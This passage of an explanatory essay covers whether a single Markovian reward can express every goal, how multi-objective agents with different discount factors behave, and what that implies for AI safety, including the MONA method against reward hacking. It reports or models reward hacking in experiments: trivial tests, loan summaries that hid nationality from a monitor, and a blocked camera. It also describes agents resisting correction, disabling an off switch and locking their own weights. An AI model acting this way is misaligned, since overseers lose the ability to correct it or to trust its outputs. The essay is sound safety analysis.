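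The owner can solve the problem by adding the robot's previous job to the state and rewarding it for changing jobs. The owner can also keep the original state and use several rewards. Suppose the robot earns one kind of point for vacuuming and another for dusting, both discounted by 0.9. The acceptable policies are worth about 5.3 points of one kind and 4.7 of the other, and the unacceptable ones are worth 10 and 0. Requiring at least 4 points of each kind therefore selects exactly the acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some vector of Markovian rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies in this broad sense.

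Abel and colleagues also measured how common inexpressible tasks are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given finite environment or reports that there is none.

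Their results cover only deterministic policies in finite environments and do not address how the reward affects learning. They usually take the discount factor as given, but some tasks still cannot be expressed even if the designer can choose it.

### Five conditions on goals

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies and define a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent such a goal exactly when the ranking meets five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth is that adding the same step before two different futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

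An agent that adds up objectives with equal discount factors meets all five conditions. The committed agent in the Peril fails only the fifth condition, because its objectives have different discount factors. The robot with two rooms also fails the fifth, because which job is better in the second room depends on the job it did in the first. The pizza committee fails the completeness condition.

An agent with a minimum requirement can fail independence. Suppose that it maximises performance, provided that its average safety score is at least 0:

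| Option | Performance | Safety | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | −1 | No |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1 | 0 | Yes |

C has a performance of 0 and a safety score of 1. The agent prefers A to B, but mixing each with C reverses its preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward hypothesis may not hold for agents with constraints.

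Bowling and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the results of Abel and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate, because their counterexamples break its conditions. It also allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, while Skalse and Abate keep it fixed. Whether the reward hypothesis is true then depends on whether all goals must meet the five conditions. A person who is impatient about play and patient about work breaks the fifth condition, but seems to have an ordinary pair of goals.

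People often violate the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues answer that the hypothesis is about goals, not how people behave while pursuing them. This answer is hard to apply to a replanning agent, which has a separate ranking of whole futures for each day. One would first have to decide which day's ranking is the goal.

### The reply that every behaviour maximises some reward

A common reply to all these counterexamples is that a reward can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show how this works for any goal that meets the first four conditions. If u(h) is the value of a history *h*, the reward for the next step is the amount by which that step changes the value. Adding up the rewards gives

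(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) = uₙ − u₀

so maximising total reward is the same as maximising the value of the final history. Suppose that the robot taxi's value is the square root of the product of its rides in A and B. A ride in A, the drive to B and a ride in B then earn 0, 0 and 1. If the taxi had skipped the first ride, the same ride in B would have earned 0.

Equivalence needs no conditions if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent does what it would do after that history, and 0 otherwise. Every deterministic agent maximises the reward defined this way from its own behaviour, including the replanning agent, the pizza committee and the thermostat. No observation of behaviour could therefore refute the claim that an agent maximises some reward, and the claim gives no reason to expect one kind of behaviour over another.

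The difficulty is clearest with prediction. An agent that chooses between work and play each day for ten days has 1,023 possible choice points, one for each history that could precede a choice. An observer sees its choice at ten of them. A reward over histories can take any values at the other 1,013 and on day 11. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that, without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, past experience would reveal little about future behaviour and learning would be impossible.

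Simple reward functions give stronger predictions because fewer behaviours are consistent with them. If an agent's reward depends only on the day's activity, ten days of play are good evidence that it will play on the eleventh. The irrevocable choice between work and play could then show that this description is wrong, whereas a reward over histories can always be chosen afterwards to fit what the agent did.

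A reward that fits in one environment may also fail in another. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be *able* to return to where it started, whether or not it does so. In a building where the cellar door locks behind anyone who goes through, a penalty for entering the cellar expresses this instruction. In another building the attic door may lock instead, so the penalty must be for entering the attic. They call a reward contingently equivalent to a task if it ranks policies correctly in one given environment, and robustly equivalent if it does so in all of them. They prove that instructions of this type always have a contingently equivalent reward but, unless they are trivial, never a robustly equivalent one.

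Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for sets of acceptable policies. A task may have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer therefore has to know which environment the agent will face. An observer who fits a reward to an agent's past behaviour has the same problem when predicting what the agent will do in a new environment.

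An agent also has trouble learning from a reward that depends on its full history. It never meets the same history twice, so it can't apply what it learns from one history to the next unless it can ignore most of the past. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may not even be able to compute such a reward. Pitis's stored weights avoid this difficulty.

### What the agent does internally

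Even when a simple reward describes an agent's behaviour perfectly, the agent may not work by maximising that reward. Russell and Zimdars's modular design with equal discount factors behaves like a single learner, but no part of it receives the combined reward. The difference shows when the owner changes the weights. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that learns each objective separately can adapt quickly, or immediately if it has already learned policies for other weights. An agent that has received only the combined reward has no record of how much came from cans and how much from upkeep, so it may have to learn again from new experience.

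Vamplew and colleagues also describe how optimising for one objective can produce an agent that pursues several others. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it has produced seek food, water, warmth, company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. A reward for reproduction may describe much of their behaviour in the environments where they evolved, but it would not predict that people use contraception and continue to have sex.

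## What changes in arguments about AI safety

Four common arguments about the dangers of AI start from an agent that maximises a single reward. The arguments are that others can exploit any agent without a consistent utility function, that a capable agent will protect its goals, that it will try to survive and gather resources, and that strong optimisation leads to extreme outcomes. Each argument relies on a different property of the single-reward agent. An agent with several objectives on different time horizons may lack some of these properties, depending on whether it commits to its first plan, replans at every step or gives each objective a veto over changes.

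### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off by its own standards. An agent with one consistent utility function never accepts such a series. The money-pump argument is that competition and self-improvement will therefore push capable agents towards having such a function.

The replanning agent in the Procrastinator's Peril is easy to exploit. On day 0, a trader offers it the contract described earlier for free, with a fine of 0.25 for each later day of play. The agent signs because it expects to work from day 1 anyway. On day 1, the trader offers to suspend the contract for one day for 0.19. The agent pays because another day of play seems to be worth 0.20. The trader can repeat this offer every morning. If the payments reduce the agent's enjoyment, its endless play is worth 0.62, instead of 1.00 without the contract.

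A committed agent turns the offer down. Measured from day 0, work on day 1 is worth 0.27 and play is worth 0.25, so it would not play even if the suspension were free. It still has two objectives with different discount factors. The threat of exploitation gives an agent a reason to rank whole futures consistently, but it can do this with weights that change over time, so the threat gives it no reason to adopt a single discount factor.

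A vetoing agent also escapes the trader, like the pizza committee, but its objectives may still gain by bargaining away their vetoes.

### Goal protection

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned several assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* One commenter illustrates the usual argument for goal protection with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to be killed. Similarly, an agent that judges a new goal by its present goal will usually reject the change. But the commenter points out that reinforcement learning keeps changing what a system pursues without giving the earlier version a chance to reject the change. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that understands the change and can act to prevent it.

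A committed agent has a reason to protect its whole schedule of changing weights. In the Peril, if the owner resets the weights to their starting values on day 1, the agent will play for one extra day, which lowers the value of its plan from 3.20 to 3.18 by the day 0 ranking. If the owner resets the weights every morning, the agent will play for ever, and the value falls to 1.00. The agent therefore has little reason to resist a single correction, but a strong reason to resist an owner who keeps the power to correct it.

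A replanning agent does not guard against its own changes of mind, because it does not expect any. It may still resist other people's changes to its objectives. If its owner proposed deleting the work objective, the agent would compare the 3.20 it expects from its current plan with the 1.00 it would get from endless play.

A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own reversals, has a reason to bind its later selves even if nobody else is trying to change it. The usual argument leaves out this incentive. In the Peril, binding them is worth up to 2.20. An agent that could modify its own software might do this by making its present weights or plan impossible to edit. Its owner would then be unable to edit them either, even though the agent only wanted to stop its later selves from playing.

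Whether a vetoing agent resists a change to its goals depends largely on what happens by default. If the change needs the agent's consent, a single objective can block it. If the change will go ahead unless the agent acts, any objective that would lose by resisting can veto the resistance. A designer who wants such an agent to accept correction should therefore make correction the default.

### Survival and resources

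One measure of an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off is how many steps' worth of its current reward it would give up to prevent a permanent shutdown. For an agent with one steady reward, this number equals its horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

A committed agent's behaviour changes over time. For example, if the can-collecting robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 0.999 for cans, and a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.001 for upkeep, it searches for cans for 97 steps and then services itself for ever.

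| Step | Steps of current reward it would give up to avoid a permanent shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 80 | 26 |
| 90 | 55 |
| 97 and later | 100 |

The most patient objective eventually determines what a committed agent does. The robot will then have the same incentive to survive as an agent that cared only about upkeep from the start, even though its design hasn't changed. Someone who tested it only during its first 50 steps would conclude that it had a short horizon and little interest in survival.

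A replanning robot with these weights would always give up about 10 steps' worth of reward to avoid shutdown. With equal weights, it would give up about 17, although the endless searching it will actually do is worth only 10. The difference comes from servicing that it plans to do later but never does. A neglected long-term objective can therefore still motivate an agent to protect itself.

Procrastination can prevent the agent from gathering resources, but only if the benefit is small enough. Suppose the agent in the Peril can spend one day preparing, which earns nothing but permanently raises the reward for a day of work above 0.3.

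| Reward for work after preparing | Prepare today | Play today, prepare tomorrow | Never prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| 0.6 | 5.40 | 5.36 | 3.20 |

In the first row, a committed agent prepares on day 1, while a replanning agent puts it off forever. In the second row, both prepare immediately. A deadline also stops the delay. If the owner plans to switch the agent off on the evening of day 30, and disabling the switch takes a day, a replanning agent plays until day 30. It then disables the switch, because doing so and working from the next day is worth 2.70, while playing that day is worth 0.50.

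Vetoes offer little protection here, because money, energy and continued operation can help almost every objective. The pizza committee disagrees about toppings, but every member would accept more money for pizza. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post argues that an agent whose goals keep changing would also seek most of the things that are useful for many goals.

### Extreme outcomes and the case for several objectives

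Optimisation can be dangerous when a reward leaves out something people care about, because the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly higher reward. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In their 2021 reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues compare it to that paper's example of an agent that builds a company to collect more pebbles.

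*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) argues for giving AI systems several objectives. It observes that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. It accepts that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but objects to the way AI systems usually maximise such functions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to systems that serve several people whose values conflict.

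Giving an agent several objectives does not prevent extreme behaviour if the agent just sums their values. The committed can robot, for example, never does a bit of both. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas designed their soft maximin rules to prevent this. Under SFELLA, it would take a performance gain of about 194 million to offset a loss of 3 on a safety objective. This is strong protection against ordinary gains, but SFELLA's score for gains has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. An upper limit on that score would remove this possibility.

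Different horizons can also make a safety objective lose influence over time. Suppose that safety has a discount factor of 0.99 and performance has one of 0.999. Even if a committed agent starts with 1,000 times as much weight on safety, the two weights are equal after about 763 steps, and safety then counts for less and less relative to performance. A designer can avoid this by giving safety the highest discount factor, but a patient safety objective may also strengthen the agent's incentive to stay switched on, depending on what the objective measures. An agent rewarded for keeping a building safe has a reason to keep running, whereas one penalised only for damage it causes does not, because it causes no further damage once it is off.

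Having several objectives does not by itself protect something that none of them represents. A robot with separate objectives for clean floors, battery charge and speed will still break a vase if breaking it helps with all three. The best argument for several objectives is that designers can list more of what people value and inspect each one separately, but they still have to think of including the vase.

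One commenter on nostalgebraist's post is more hopeful, suggesting that people and AI systems both have a wide distribution of values that varies with the situation. If the distributions overlap, partial alignment is possible, and a small error need not be catastrophic. This is plausible for an agent that continues to balance its values, but less reassuring for a committed agent whose most patient value is one people don't share, because the overlap in its other values will matter less and less.

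### Does a capable AI need one fixed goal?

nostalgebraist's post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* questions the assumption that an advanced AI will have an outermost layer, which the post calls a wrapper, with one goal that never changes. On this assumption, the AI's useful abilities, such as inferring what people are thinking, all serve subgoals. The fixed goal directs these abilities, and nothing the AI discovers by using them can change it.

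Humans are nostalgebraist's main counterexample. They became far more capable than other apes without such a wrapper, and they often change their goals and welcome the change. Their general abilities work for many different goals, so it is unclear why training would add a single permanent one. Whether AIs have a wrapper matters because nostalgebraist thinks that agents with one are inevitably hard to align, while an AI without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

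One commenter replies that a capable AI may start with unstable goals and then stabilise them, because stable agents are better at steering the future. An agent with unstable goals can still want stability, because its selves at different times can all agree that one goal should last, even if each would choose a different one. In the commenter's example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Alternatively, the two could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, instead of undoing each other's work.

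The comparison with Alice works best for selves that keep returning, because they can reward or punish each other. The day 0 self in the Peril never returns, and its successors cannot bargain with it before it acts. If it can bind them, it can impose its own plan. Simultaneous objectives are more like the two Alices, because all of them can be part of a bargain and each can block one that gives it nothing.

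Merging the parts into one agent may also make it more dangerous than the parts were separately. If parts with different discount factors agree on a Pareto optimal plan, they generally form a committed agent that gives more weight to the most patient part over time. An impatient part might accept this bargain in exchange for getting its way this month. The merged agent would then abandon its short-term goals on schedule and gain the long-term incentives that a replanning agent never acts on consistently.

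Other commenters doubt that the parts will merge completely. One suggests that a decentralised AI might work like a market and so need not develop a single utility function. The same commenter thinks the first transformative AI systems may well have no single goal, even if sufficiently advanced ones eventually do. This middle position is reasonable, but the discussion offers no experiments showing how strong the pressure to merge is. Even if its parts don't merge, an AI that changes its goals can be dangerous because it may seek resources for each goal.

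### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

A designer can limit the horizon over which training optimises an agent's behaviour, instead of relying on the agent's objectives to restrain one another. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this kind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. A multi-step hack requires a combination of at least two steps.

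Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. If an action makes it possible to cheat ten steps later, training therefore strengthens it. MONA works differently:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what actually follows.
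3. The agent receives any immediate reward plus a reward for the overseer's approval.
4. Training adjusts that action using this total alone and passes back no reward from later steps.

An agent trained with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is optimised as if its discount factor were zero. It can still learn to carry out long plans because the overseer approves of useful early steps, but only if the overseer can see why those steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the state and rewards of the present step, but not those of later steps. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

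They tested the method in three environments designed to make hacking possible:

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better code when judged by separate tests |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Summaries that secretly conveyed the nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
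| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The first two tasks had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so an agent could score higher by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this, and the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 under both ordinary training and MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

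In the camera task, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task reliably, but it still did well without cheating over a range of horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for a neural-network version, taken from the original project's published data. After ordinary training, the hacking rate was 91.5%, and the agent did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

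These are strong results, but the approval in the camera task came from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced that policy with two learned models, one predicting the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference as approval. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so its low success rate may be due more to the short training than to learned approval. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because the agent rarely finished the task.

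Approval has to be independent of what actually happens. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent learned to convey nationality in a way that influenced the copy, and the hack returned. In the extreme case, where the overseer watches the whole task and uses the final reward as approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer can safely base approval on long-term predictions only if it doesn't simply substitute the results of the agent's plan for those predictions.

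A variant of MONA optimises over a fixed number of steps and ignores all later rewards, whereas a low discount factor still gives distant rewards some weight. A longer cut-off does not always bring a higher reward. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because it takes a path that looks good for two steps but turns out badly on the third.

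MONA's main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies its overseer fails to recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players initially took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned that move. With perfect approval, MONA can find an optimal policy, and with approval based on an expert's values it does at least as well as the expert, assuming perfect optimisation. Neither result shows that a real overseer's judgement will be good enough.

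MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent can still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. MONA does not remove goals an agent acquired before this training either. For these reasons, and because of the cost, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

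### Learning what people with several horizons want

An AI meant to serve people must also work out what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's reward from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they maximise a single reward with a known discount factor. If the person has several objectives on different time horizons, the AI can become confident in a wrong and harmful conclusion about what they want.

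Suppose that an assistant wants to help someone with the preferences in the Peril, who replans every morning. It could watch what she does, or ask her each day to choose the next day's activity. These lead to different conclusions:

| Evidence | Conclusion | What the assistant arranges | Value to her on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actions today | Play is better than work | Play every day | 1.00 |
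| Her choices for tomorrow | Work is better than play | Work every day | 3.00 |
| Both, with a separate discount factor for each objective | She wants play now and work later | Play today, then work | 3.20 |

The assistant makes its worst mistake when it relies only on her actions, although they seem to be the most direct evidence. It might even remove opportunities to work because she never takes them. An assistant that dismissed her play as a lapse would do much better, but it would still misunderstand her, because she does want to play today.

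Even with a single objective, behaviour may not reveal how much someone values later rewards. Suppose a person takes a reward of 1 now instead of a larger reward in ten steps. If her discount factor is 0.5, the later reward could be worth almost 1,024 to her when it arrives. If it is 0.9, the later reward must be worth less than 2.9, and if it is 0.99, less than about 1.1. An observer who overestimates her patience may therefore underestimate how much she values the later reward.

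*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which several experts share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In its example, intensive-care doctors decide when to take patients off ventilators. The doctors may have the same goal, but those who act sooner may be giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

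Yao and colleagues analyse a common method of inferring rewards from experts' behaviour, which assumes that experts choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that reproduces the experts' behaviour, which at least reveals the mistake. Otherwise, exactly one reward reproduces it, apart from an added constant. That reward may not be the true one, and because it fits the behaviour perfectly, the observer has no sign of the mistake.

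One approach is to infer the experts' discount factors and their shared reward together. One algorithm for this tries different sets of discount factors and, for each set, looks for a reward that makes every expert's behaviour optimal. It also requires the experts to remain distinguishable, since simpler methods may assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently. In experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. Having several experts therefore helps, because one reward has to explain all their behaviour.

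A single person with several objectives presents the reverse problem, because each objective adds an unknown reward and an unknown discount factor, but the observer still sees only one person's behaviour. Watching the same behaviour for more days may add no information, as with the person who plays every day. The observer needs to see choices that distinguish the horizons, such as the same two options offered at different delays, or a chance to pay for a commitment. For example, if she would pay to make herself work tomorrow, she probably does not think that playing every day is the best long-term plan.

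Evidence can show that a user's preferences conflict over time, but the assistant still has to decide which of them to serve. If it enforces the commitment she makes today, it lets today's preferences override tomorrow's, but if it releases her whenever she asks, it helps her procrastinate.
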